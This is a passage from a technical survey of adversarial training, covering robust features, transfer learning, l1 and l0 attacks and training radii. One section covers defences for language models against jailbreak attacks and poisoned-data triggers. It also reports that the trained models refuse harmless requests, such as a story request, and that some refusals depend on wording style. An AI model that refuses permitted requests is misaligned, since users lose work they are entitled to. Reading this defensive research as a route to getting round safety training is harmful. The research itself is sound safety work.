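Later work found limits to these results. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not carry useful features of this kind, so the explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained without labels. They also found that ordinary training on robust features left networks largely non-robust under AutoAttack. This second finding undermines the 21.9% in the first experiment more than the 63.3% in the second, because the 63.3% is a clean accuracy and does not depend on the strength of a test attack.

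### Transfer to new tasks

Transfer learning uses a network trained on one large dataset as the starting point for another task. Ordinary networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better. Adversarial training with an l2 radius of 3 lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 62.8%, so it might be expected to hurt transfer.

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found the opposite on most of 12 image datasets. They trained ImageNet networks at a range of radii. To adapt the networks to a new dataset, they either trained only a new final layer (the fixed-feature version) or continued to train all the weights (the full version).

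The fixed-feature gains were largest on CIFAR-10, where robust networks reached 95.5% accuracy and ordinary ones 81.3%, and on CIFAR-100, where robust networks reached 81.1% and ordinary ones 60.1%. Robust networks showed no gain on a dataset of flower species, reaching 91.8% compared with 91.9% for ordinary ones. Differences were generally smaller when all the weights could change.

The two CIFAR datasets are unusual because their images are tiny and must be enlarged before an ImageNet network can use them. When Salman and his co-authors shrank the other datasets' images to the same size and enlarged them again, the best radius for those datasets also increased. Much of the large gain on CIFAR may therefore come from image resolution. The robust networks also had an advantage because their radius was chosen separately for each dataset, while the ordinary networks had only one setting. All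 the accuracies are for unaltered images, so the gains do not measure robustness on the new task.

### Perturbing the embeddings of language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can replace or add a token but cannot change it slightly, so PGD does not work on the text directly. However, the model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and an attack can add a small perturbation to that vector as it would to an image.

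Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, built a training method on this idea. They used ten attack steps and gave each token its own l2 budget, so the total perturbation can grow with the length of the prompt. Because typical embedding sizes differ between models, they set ε relative to the average size of a model's embeddings. The ratio was 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.1 for two smaller models, Gemma and Phi-3-Mini.

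The attack also has a different goal from the one on image classifiers. It looks for the perturbation that makes one particular harmful answer ŷ to a harmful request x most likely. The weight update then makes a refusal y more likely and the harmful answer less likely:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

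The last term trains the model on ordinary conversations, with prompts x_u and answers y_u. Without it, the model could learn to refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT. Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model's probabilities for the two answers with the original model's, which discourages large departures from the original model.

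The main advantage of CAT and CAPO over earlier methods is that they need less computation. R2D2, which trains against attacks made of real tokens, needs 2,570 forward and backward passes for each adversarial example, while CAT and CAPO need 20. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with either CAT or CAPO.

It is not obvious that this training should help against attacks made of real text. If two embeddings have the same length and are roughly perpendicular, replacing one token with the other moves the embedding by about 1.4 times its length, which is 14 to 28 times the training radius. Many attacks also add new tokens, which the training budget doesn't allow. Even a perfect solution of the min-max problem would therefore not guarantee robustness to real-text attacks, and the evidence for the method is purely experimental.

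Xhonneux and colleagues tested three kinds of automated text attack on 40 harmful requests. One of these uses a second language model to rewrite the request, and its success rate on Zephyr-7B was 10% after CAT and 40% after R2D2. With CAPO, none of the three attacks succeeded on Phi-3-Mini, though with only 40 requests the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. Fine-tuning Gemma in the same way but without perturbations did not make it robust, so the perturbations were necessary. Training with one attack step instead of ten gave similar robustness but reduced usefulness slightly more.

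They also reported a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under a text attack, and suggested using embedding attacks in testing as a substitute that takes less compute. The evidence for this is weak, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what such a correlation would give with only four models.

### The cost in usefulness

A larger radius made Gemma more robust but less useful. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius from 0.00125 to 0.3, along with a second setting that controls how far the model may move from the original. The resulting models ranged from highly robust but no longer useful to slightly more useful than the original but less robust. At the radii they chose for their main experiments, scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests fell somewhat but remained considerable.

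Those tests can miss a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests, because most of them leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a conversation, whereas safety tests include it. A model may therefore answer test questions normally and still refuse most requests in a chat. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful training examples and counted refusals with the template included. The R2D2 model refused many of them, including a request to tell a story, while the CAT model refused far fewer.

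Models from both kinds of training also sometimes refused a request worded in one style and accepted it in another, whether or not it was harmful. They had evidently learned to recognise the style of the training examples as well as their content. More varied training requests would address this more directly than a larger radius.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation further inside a language model, to its activations, which are the vectors each layer produces for every token. The attack changes the activations at one or more layers, and the remaining layers compute the answer from the changed values. The hope is that this can trigger harmful behaviour during training that an attack on the input would miss.

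Casper and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 with an untargeted attack, which raises the usual training loss without aiming for a particular output. Xhonneux and colleagues note that in some cases it helped remove triggers that text models had learned from poisoned training data. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made the attack targeted. They too used PGD with an l2 limit, and they perturbed several layers at once. Their models resisted text attacks better than models trained with R2D2, and training them took orders of magnitude less computation.

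Results from 2025 are less favourable to training on continuous perturbations alone. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) counts a harmful request as a failure if any one of several attacks succeeds on it. This is stricter than measuring each attack separately, because a defence that usually resists each attack can still fail often against an attacker who tries them all. Earlier defences failed on more than 50% of requests by this measure. *MixAT* combines attacks made of real text with embedding perturbations during training, which reduced the figure to below 20% with a similar amount of computation.

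Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that after latent adversarial training, the difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests was concentrated in fewer directions. This made the model harder to attack with directions taken from other models, but easier to attack with directions computed from its own activations. Attacking with the model's own directions requires access to its internals, so this weakness matters mainly for models whose weights are public.

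Continuous training remains attractive because it takes little compute. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) attributes this efficiency to the fast PGD search in the embedding space, and describes the search for strong text attacks as the compute-intensive part of the alternative. Mixed training keeps most of this efficiency if the text attacks take little compute to produce.

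## Training with an l1 budget

Training with an l1 budget also changes only the attack in the usual loop, but it has failed far more often than l2 or l∞ training. The steepest l1 step changes only one pixel value, which makes the attack too slow for training. Training with faster versions has produced networks that resist the attack used in training but almost no others.

### The steepest step

Under an l1 budget, the step with the largest predicted rise in the loss puts its whole length on the largest entry of the input gradient g:

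$$v=\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_j)\,e_j,\qquad j=\arg\max_i|g_i|$$

Here α is the step size, and e_j is the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. For the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) and a step size of 0.5, the step is (0.5, 0, 0, 0), and the predicted rise in the loss is 2. Changing all four values by 0.125 each would use as much of the budget but raise the loss by only about 1.1.

The steepest step is the best single step as long as the gradient stays constant along it. But it changes only one pixel value, so a ten-step attack can change at most ten of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Tramèr and Boneh considered this too inefficient for training and designed an attack that changes many values in each step.

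### SLIDE

Their attack, SLIDE (Sparse l1 Descent), selects the largest gradient entries, ignores the differences in size among them, and divides the step equally:

$$v=\alpha\,\frac{e}{\|e\|_1},\qquad e_i=\begin{cases}\operatorname{sign}(g_i)&\text{if }|g_i|\text{ is among the largest fraction }k\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If k selects three of the four values in the example, the step is (0.17, −0.17, 0.17, 0). Its predicted rise is 1.3, less than the steepest step's 2, but it changes three pixel values instead of one. SLIDE also skips any pixel value at 0 or 1 if the gradient would push it outside that range.

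On CIFAR-10, each step usually changes 1% of the pixel values, or about 31. With a radius of 12, Croce and Hein used a step size of 3.06, which changes each selected value by about 0.1.

Tramèr and Boneh ran SLIDE for up to 1,000 steps against ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. With a suitable fraction, it reached far higher losses than steepest ascent. It also beat a Frank–Wolfe attack, an earlier l1 method whose steps shrink during the search. They suspected that the shrinking steps give too much weight to the start of the search, making it more likely to end at a poor local maximum. SLIDE was about as strong as EAD, an optimisation attack that takes more computation.

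### Projection by soft thresholding

The l2 projection shrinks every entry of a perturbation by the same factor. The l1 projection instead subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every entry and sets an entry to zero if it is smaller than λ:

$$\Pi(\delta)_i=\operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max(|\delta_i|-\lambda,\,0)$$

This operation is called soft thresholding. If δ is outside the budget, λ is the amount that brings its l1 norm down to ε.

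Suppose the radius is 1 and a step has taken the perturbation to (0.9, −0.5, 0.2, 0), whose l1 norm is 1.6. Soft thresholding moves each nonzero entry 0.2 closer to zero, which gives (0.7, −0.3, 0, 0), with an l1 norm of 1. Dividing every entry by 1.6 would also give an l1 norm of 1, but it would move the perturbation a Euclidean distance of 0.39, compared with 0.35 for soft thresholding.

The projection has set the third entry to zero. An l1 projection tends to do this to small entries, so it makes perturbations sparser even when the step is not sparse. Finding λ requires sorting the entries by size, which takes time proportional to d log d for d pixel values and adds little to the time needed to compute a gradient.

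### The pixel range cuts the budget

Keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1 has little effect on the l2 and l∞ budgets, because their usual radii rarely allow a large change to any one value. An l1 ball of radius 12, however, contains perturbations that change a single value by 12, when no pixel value can change by more than 1. The allowed perturbations are therefore only the part of the l1 ball that keeps the image valid, and Croce and Hein showed that this part has a quite different shape from the full ball.

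Earlier l1 attacks, including SLIDE, projected onto the ball and then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. With the same perturbation as before, (0.9, −0.5, 0.2, 0), and original pixel values of (0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5), projection gives (0.7, −0.3, 0, 0). The first pixel value can rise by only 0.3, so clipping reduces the perturbation to (0.3, −0.3, 0, 0). The result has an l1 norm of 0.6, which leaves 40% of the budget unused.

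The exact projection handles both conditions together. Write γ_i for the distance that pixel value i can move in the direction of δ_i before it reaches 0 or 1. Then

$$\Pi_{\text{exact}}(\delta)_i=\operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\,\min\big(\max(|\delta_i|-\lambda,0),\,\gamma_i\big)$$

where λ is zero if the limits γ_i alone bring the norm down to ε or less. In the example they bring it to exactly 1, so the result is (0.3, −0.5, 0.2, 0). This perturbation uses the whole budget and changes three pixel values instead of two.

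Croce and Hein proved that clipping after the l1 projection never uses more of the budget than the exact projection and, under mild conditions, uses strictly less. They also simulated attack steps on random images. When a step changed fewer than about 50 values, as SLIDE's do, the clipped perturbations ended up deep inside the l1 ball, while the exact projections stayed on its surface. An attack that clips therefore has trouble reaching a large part of the allowed set. The exact projection takes essentially the same time to compute, and in tests on two CIFAR-10 networks it improved almost every attack, though SLIDE only slightly.

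The pixel range also changes the steepest step. The best first-order perturbation within the real budget comes from a simple rule: take the pixel values in order of gradient size, and move each one all the way to 0 or 1 until the budget runs out. For the same image, a radius of 1 and the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1), the first value rises by 0.3, the second falls by 0.6, and the third rises by the remaining 0.1. (The second and third gradient entries are equally large, so their order makes no difference to the predicted rise.)

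The number of values this step changes depends on how far each one can move before reaching 0 or 1. If pixel values are spread evenly over that range, the average distance is 0.5, so a budget of 12 is enough to change about 24 of them (the exact expected number is 24.7). This partly justifies SLIDE, which changes 31 values per step, a number chosen for practical reasons without a theory behind it. But SLIDE fixes that number in advance, even though the right one differs from image to image.

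### l1-APGD

Croce and Hein built these corrections into an l1 version of APGD, their attack with an adaptive step size. It uses the exact projection and SLIDE's form of step, but adjusts both the number of values in the step and the step size as it runs:

1. **Start wide.** The first steps have a size of ε and change a fifth of all pixel values, about 614 on CIFAR-10. Steps of 25 values would make slow progress when the attack has few steps to spend.
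2. **Narrow the step.** After every 4% of the steps, the attack counts how many pixel values differ from the original in the best perturbation so far. The next steps change two thirds of that number.
3. **Adjust the step size.** If the number of values per step has fallen by less than 5% since the last check, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. If the number has fallen further, the attack resets the step size to ε and returns to the best perturbation.

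The reset lets the sparser steps reach perturbations within the budget that the denser steps could not. By the end of a run, the steps changed around 2ε values on average, close to the theoretical figure, although the algorithm does not enforce this.

For testing, the attack also begins with larger budgets. The first 30% of steps use a radius of 3ε, the next 30% use 2ε, and the last 40% use ε. Each time the radius shrinks, the attack projects the perturbation onto the smaller set. The worst perturbations probably lie on edges and corners of the budget, which are hard to find from inside. These points are in the interior of a larger ball, so the search can approach them from any side.

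Croce and Hein plotted the attacks' progress on two networks, and on both, 25 steps of l1-APGD were more effective than 100 steps of SLIDE or of the l1 attack by Maini and colleagues. With 100 steps, l1-APGD was the strongest of eight attacks on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 networks. Croce and Hein also varied the fraction of coordinates that SLIDE updates at each step, trying five values from 0.1% to 10%, and l1-APGD still beat the best of them on the same 11 networks. Attacking 1,000 images took 27 seconds with l1-APGD, only slightly longer than the 25 seconds with SLIDE.

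### l1-AutoAttack

The l1 version of AutoAttack has the same four parts as the original, with l1-APGD in place of APGD. For each of its two losses, it runs l1-APGD five times for 100 steps. Square Attack also had to change, because clipping its square patches to the pixel range worked badly under l1. The new version makes each candidate perturbation three times as large and then applies the exact projection, which leaves a sparser and more effective perturbation.

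The twelfth network shows why the ensemble includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Its unusual activation function masks gradients. The network's accuracy was 41.4% under 100 steps of l1-APGD, 20.2% under Square Attack, and 16.9% under the whole ensemble.

Earlier reported l1 robust accuracies were too high. Maini and colleagues had reported 54% and 53% for two networks trained against several norms, and l1-AutoAttack reduced these to 46.8% and 46.5%. Another published network fell from a reported 59.6% to 7.6%. Croce and Hein also compared l1-AutoAttack with a combination of five older attacks that used more than twice as much computation, and l1-AutoAttack matched or beat the combination on 8 of the 12 networks.

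### How multi-step training collapses

Better attacks matter for training too, because l1 training had often produced weak defences. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with multi-step l1 PGD at a radius of 12 and found that its true robust accuracy was below 8%. The network's gradients were unreliable for finding adversarial examples. In the same year, Liu and colleagues reported an l1-trained network whose robust accuracy fell by more than half when they replaced PGD with a stronger attack. Both groups got their best l1 results by training against several norms together.

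Croce and Hein trained a network with ten-step SLIDE at a radius of 12, changing 1% of the values per step, and tested it throughout training with both SLIDE and 100-step l1-APGD. At first the network resisted both attacks. Around the 4,000th weight update, its accuracy under l1-APGD dropped to nearly zero, while its accuracy under ten-step SLIDE remained high, even on test images. Researchers knew this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, mainly from training with a single attack step.

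Two changes to the training attack prevented it. Raising SLIDE's fraction from 1% to 5% kept training stable, but robust accuracy reached only about 50%. Training with ten steps of l1-APGD was stable and gave a better result. For training, Croce and Hein used the version with a single radius and started with steps that changed 5% of the values, about 154. All four results are for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 12:

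| Training attack | Outcome | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step l1 PGD (Maini and colleagues) | Masked gradients | Below 8% |
| SLIDE, 10 steps, 1% of values | Sudden collapse | Near 0% |
| SLIDE, 10 steps, 5% of values | Stable | About 50% |
| l1-APGD, 10 steps | Stable | 60.3% |

The ResNet-18 trained against l1-APGD had a clean accuracy of 87.1% and a robust accuracy of 60.3% under l1-AutoAttack, more than eight points above the best earlier network in the comparison. Because l1-AutoAttack is built around l1-APGD, it might overestimate this network's robustness. Any such effect is small, since the five older attacks combined lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 59.7%. SLIDE alone, even with ten restarts, left accuracy at 65.9%.

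Multi-step l1 training had also worked before, under easier conditions. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh noticed that networks overfit to SLIDE when its fraction stayed constant. They used a new random fraction between 0.5% and 20% for each attack and increased the number of steps from 10 to 20. Their CIFAR-10 network had 90.8% clean accuracy and 66.2% accuracy under three l1 attacks combined. But the radius was only 7.8 and l1-APGD did not yet exist, so the 66.2% is not comparable with the 60.3% above.

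### Is sparsity the cause?

Croce and Hein hypothesized that standard l1 attacks produce perturbations of similar sparsity every time, so a network could learn to resist those perturbations and remain vulnerable to all others within the budget. They left the question of why l1-APGD avoids the collapse to later work.

The results with SLIDE support part of this explanation. SLIDE is usually a weaker attack at a fraction of 5% than at 1%, yet training was stable at 5% and collapsed at 1%, so attack strength alone cannot explain the collapse. A lack of variety cannot fully explain it either, because the fraction is fixed in both cases. The simpler reading is that steps of 31 values (1%) are too sparse, while steps of 154 values (5%) cover enough of the budget to prevent the collapse.

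In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) similarly trace the problem to coordinate descent, their term for steps that change only the pixel values with the largest gradient entries. These steps are strongly biased towards sparse perturbations, and a network that overfits to sparse perturbations can become vulnerable to denser ones within the same budget.

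The evidence is still indirect because the successful methods differ from the failed ones in more than sparsity. Tramèr and Boneh also doubled the number of steps, and l1-APGD also changes the projection and the step size. Separating these causes would require comparing training attacks of equal strength that differ only in how they spread the perturbation.

### Fast-EG-l1

Jiang and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method with one attack step per update. Fast-EG-l1 (EG stands for Euclidean geometry) takes the l2 step, which follows the full gradient, and then projects the result onto an l1 ball:

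$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\|\delta\|_1\le\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}\left(\delta+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right),\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{train}}=2\varepsilon$$

A step of size √ε is long enough to reach any perturbation in the l1 budget from the original image, if it points in the right direction. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so the sum of the squared changes is at most the sum of the absolute changes, which the budget limits to ε. Every perturbation in the budget therefore has a Euclidean length of at most √ε.

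For the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) and a radius of 1, the step from δ = 0 is (0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which has an l1 norm of 1.8. This is within the training radius of 2, so all four changes remain. With a training radius of 1, soft thresholding would reduce the perturbation to (0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0), removing the smallest change.

The difference from SLIDE is larger on real images. If the 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image followed a normal distribution, one Fast-EG-l1 step at a radius of 12 would change about 770 pixel values after projection, compared with 31 for a SLIDE step.

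The results below are robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, and training time, in hours. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. NuAT, N-FGSM and FGSM-RS are other one-step training methods.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, radius 12 | Hours | CIFAR-100, radius 6 | Hours | ImageNet-100, radius 72 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 55.8 | 2.58 | 42.2 | 2.58 | – | – |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.3 | 0.67 | 38.0 | 0.67 | 46.7 | 22.1 |
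| NuAT | 48.4 | 1.01 | 36.5 | 1.05 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| N-FGSM | 44.2 | 0.65 | 35.8 | 0.66 | 30.3 | 23.5 |
| FGSM-RS | 36.3 | 0.76 | 33.2 | 0.71 | 36.6 | 22.1 |

Fast-EG-l1 was the most robust of the one-step methods on all three datasets, though its lead over NuAT was only one to two points. Compared with APGD training, it took about a quarter of the time and lost 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100. Multi-step training is still the better choice when there is enough compute for it. The APGD network here is 4.5 points below the 60.3% that Croce and Hein reported at the same radius, probably because the two groups trained their networks differently. The single-step method may therefore lose more robustness than the table suggests.

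The doubled training radius turns out to be essential. Jiang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 while testing every network at a radius of 12:

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69.7% | 38.2% |
| 18 | 78.4% | 48.9% |
| 24 | 76.1% | 50.3% |
| 30 | 72.8% | 49.6% |
| 36 | 70.1% | 48.1% |

When the training and test radii were equal, Fast-EG-l1 performed worse than N-FGSM. Increasing the training radius from 12 to 18 raised both clean and robust accuracy by about ten points, even though training against stronger perturbations usually lowers clean accuracy. The smaller radius may have done worse because projecting onto the smaller ball makes the perturbations sparse again, which undoes much of the benefit of the Euclidean step. Above 18, clean accuracy fell as the radius grew, as is usual. Robust accuracy changed little between 18 and 36, so the method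 does not depend on an exact choice of radius.

### Do attacks need concentrated changes?

The sparsity explanation assumes that an l1 budget contains effective perturbations that are not sparse. Shirian and colleagues tested this assumption by using their limits on the change to any single pixel value in l1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN. FMN looks for the smallest successful perturbation. They set the l1 radius to 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 20 on ImageNet.

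The limit for each combination of attack, dataset and ordinary network was the tightest one found that preserved at least 95% of the attack's success, so the high success rates at these limits partly reflect how the limits were chosen. The limits themselves are more informative, and in all 18 cases they were between 2/255 and 32/255. An attacker using a full budget of 4 has to alter at least 64 pixel values if no change exceeds 16/255, and at least 510 if no change exceeds 2/255.

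They measured the spread of a perturbation by its effective support:

$$S_{\text{eff}}(\delta)=\frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

The effective support is 12 for twelve equal changes and close to 1 for one large change with many tiny ones. At the chosen limits, the median effective support nearly tripled and the largest single change fell by 80%. Against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, l1-APGD succeeded on 96.0% of images without a limit and on 92.7% with a limit of 16/255. SLIDE generally needed looser limits and spread its perturbations less, as expected from its sparse steps.

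The attack has to enforce the limit during its search. When Shirian and colleagues instead ran an attack without a limit and clipped its result, the success rate was up to 88 percentage points lower. Clipping removes part of the perturbation after the search has ended, so the attack cannot use the freed budget elsewhere. The older l1 attacks lose budget in a similar way when they clip to the pixel range.

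The limit made l1-APGD more successful in two cases. Its success rate rose from 63.5% to 67.3% on an ImageNet vision transformer and from 97.4% to 98.3% on a CIFAR-100 network. Every perturbation that obeys the limit is also allowed without it, so the unrestricted search must have missed some adversarial examples. Even l1-APGD can therefore favour concentrated perturbations when spread-out ones would work better.

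These findings make it plausible that a network trained only on sparse perturbations would remain easy to fool within the same l1 budget. They are not a direct test of the explanation, because the 18 cases involve ordinary networks and a third of the usual CIFAR-10 radius.

### l0 budgets as the limiting case

An l0 budget limits only the number of changed pixel values. Since no value can change by more than 1, every perturbation of at most 12 values also lies within an l1 budget of 12. A network that is truly robust at that l1 radius is therefore robust to all of these perturbations.

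The converse is false because an l1 budget also allows averages of these perturbations. With an l0 budget of one value, an attacker may choose (1, 0) or (0, 1), but not their average, (0.5, 0.5), which changes two values. All three have an l1 norm of 1, so an l1 budget of 1 allows them all. A search under l1 can therefore use such averages to move gradually from one pixel to another. Under l0 it has to jump, and the gradient at the current image gives little indication of which pixel to choose next.

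PGD therefore needs a different design. In *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, Zhong, Huang and Liu developed one called sparse-PGD and found it efficient enough for adversarial training. For testing, they paired it with a black-box attack, much as AutoAttack includes Square Attack.

Training with a single attack step takes less compute, but it also leads to catastrophic overfitting under an l0 budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* (2025), by the same researchers, attributes this to one-step attacks choosing the wrong pixels to change. Existing remedies designed for l1, l2 and l∞ did not fully solve the problem. For example, varying the size of the budget during training helped only partly. Fast-EG-l1's remedy of spreading the perturbation widely cannot be used, because an l0 budget rules out dense perturbations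 by definition.

Zhong and colleagues also found, in theory and in experiments, that the loss landscape of l0 training is more rugged than that of l1, l2 or l∞ training. They address this by smoothing the loss instead of changing the attack.

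## How the size of the budget changes the result

Most of the experiments so far used one conventional radius for each norm. Training with a larger radius usually makes the model more robust to larger perturbations but lowers its clean accuracy. If the radius is too large, the attacker can change what the picture shows, so that the original label is no longer correct.

### Comparing radii across norms

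If an attacker changes each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount c, the perturbation has an l∞ norm of c, an l2 norm of 55.4c (the square root of 3,072 is 55.4) and an l1 norm of 3,072c. The table applies this to the usual radii:

| Budget | Even change to every value | l2 norm of that change | l1 norm of that change | Largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
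| l∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 8/255 |
| l2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.5 |
| l1, 12 | 1/255 | 0.22 | 12 | 1 |

An attacker who changes every value equally can change each one eight times as much under l∞ as under l1. The l1 budget allows larger changes than l∞ when they are concentrated in a few values. It lets an attacker turn twelve values from black to full brightness, a change with an l2 norm of 3.46, about seven times the l2 radius.

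The same ε allows different amounts of change under different norms. A radius of 0.5 is the usual budget under l2 but only 1/24 of the usual budget under l1. Under l∞, it is enough to turn any image uniformly grey.

The effect of a budget also depends on image size. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so changing every value by the same amount gives seven times the l2 norm and 49 times the l1 norm. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) scaled the l2 radius roughly with the square root of the number of values, from 0.5 for CIFAR-10 to 3 for ImageNet.

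Another way to compare radii is by the accuracy that adversarial training can reach at each one. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at many radii and recorded the best accuracy at each test radius. The radii here are on the 0-to-1 pixel scale:

| l∞ radius | Accuracy | l2 radius | Accuracy | l1 radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
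| 1/255 | 91.0% | 0.16 | 90.1% | 0.76 | 92.2% |
| 2/255 | 87.8% | 0.31 | 86.4% | 1.5 | 90.0% |
| 4/255 | 81.6% | 0.63 | 79.6% | 3.1 | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 71.3% | 1.3 | 67.3% | 6.1 | 73.8% |
| 16/255 | 46.5% | 2.5 | 49.9% | 24.5 | 47.4% |
| 32/255 | 23.1% | 10.0 | 17.3% | 97.9 | 35.3% |

By this measure, 16/255 under l∞, 2.5 under l2 and 24.5 under l1 are about equally hard, and the usual l2 radius of 0.5 is the easiest of the three conventional budgets. The accuracies are high because each attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that can aim for any wrong class. The l1 results also depend on the training methods of 2019. Croce and Hein later reached 60.3% accuracy at an l1 radius of 12 under a much harder test, so we can't tell from the table whether the usual l1 or l∞ budget is harder.

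The range of radii can also bias a comparison. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) deliberately narrowed the ranges for some attacks, which made their l1 attack look stronger than it did over the full range.

### Training radius and test radius

The students at MadryLab who wrote the *robustness* library trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 without attacks and at three l2 radii, then tested each network with 100-step PGD. All accuracies are percentages:

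| Test radius | Ordinary training | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 95.3 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 |
| 0.25 | 7.3 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 62.1 | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 40.2 | 52.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 18.1 |

Clean accuracy falls faster as the budget grows. Raising the budget from 0 to 0.5 lowers it by 4.4 points, and raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers it by another 9.2.

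Training at a larger radius than the test radius sometimes helps. At a test radius of 0.25, the network trained at 0.5 did slightly better than the one trained at 0.25. At a test radius of 0.5, however, training at 1.0 did not help. The network trained at 1.0 kept 84% of its correct predictions under attack, compared with 77% for the network trained at 0.5, but it classified too few images correctly without an attack to benefit from this stability.

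Networks keep some robustness beyond the training radius. The network trained at 0.5 still classified 40.2% of images correctly when attacked at twice that radius. Accuracy can fall much more abruptly on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at an l∞ radius of 0.3 and attacked it over a range of radii. At smaller radii it was at least as accurate as at 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after 0.3. The threshold filters that Tramèr and Boneh found in such a network are a likely reason for the drop.

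The l1 network that Croce and Hein trained at a radius of 12 was 70.6% accurate at a radius of 8, about ten points higher than at 12.

Several groups have tried training slightly beyond the test radius under l∞. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) kept the test radius at 8/255 and raised the training radius to 9.6/255. Robust accuracy rose from 50.8% to 51.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.6%. They saw no similar gain with TRADES, possibly because it already controls the balance between the two accuracies.

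A larger increase in the radius gives a worse trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports results for ReBAT, a recent training method, with the radius raised to 10/255 partway through training. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.7% to 50.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.6%. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), which uses a variant of adversarial training, found that training radii of 1/255 and 12/255 gave less robust networks at a test radius of 8/255 than training radii in between.

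ImageNet networks lose more clean accuracy when the training radius grows. When MadryLab doubled the l∞ training radius from 4/255 to 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 62.4% to 47.9%. Accuracy against attacks of radius 4/255 stayed at about 33%, and accuracy against attacks of radius 8/255 rose from 12.7% to 19.5%.

Teymourian and colleagues extended the CIFAR-10 range with SORA, their one-step training method. The robust accuracies below are for ten-step PGD, apparently at each network's own training radius:

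| l∞ training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| 8/255 | 79.9% | 48.6% |
| 12/255 | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| 16/255 | 67.7% | 27.1% |

Doubling the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 12 points, and the network still misclassified nearly three quarters of the attacked images. Some other one-step methods lost nearly all their robustness at 16/255.

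A large l∞ radius can also weaken a network against other kinds of attack. Kang and colleagues scored ImageNet-100 networks on six attacks absent from training, including elastic warping and simulated fog and snow. A score of 100 means a network did as well as the best networks trained against the attack itself. The mean score was 14.0 after ordinary training, rose to 42.3 with an l∞ radius of 4/255, and fell to 31.8 at 32/255. Between those two radii, the score against l∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so testing against l∞ attacks alone would have missed the decline. With l2 training, the mean score levelled off at about 50 instead of falling.

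### Does robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

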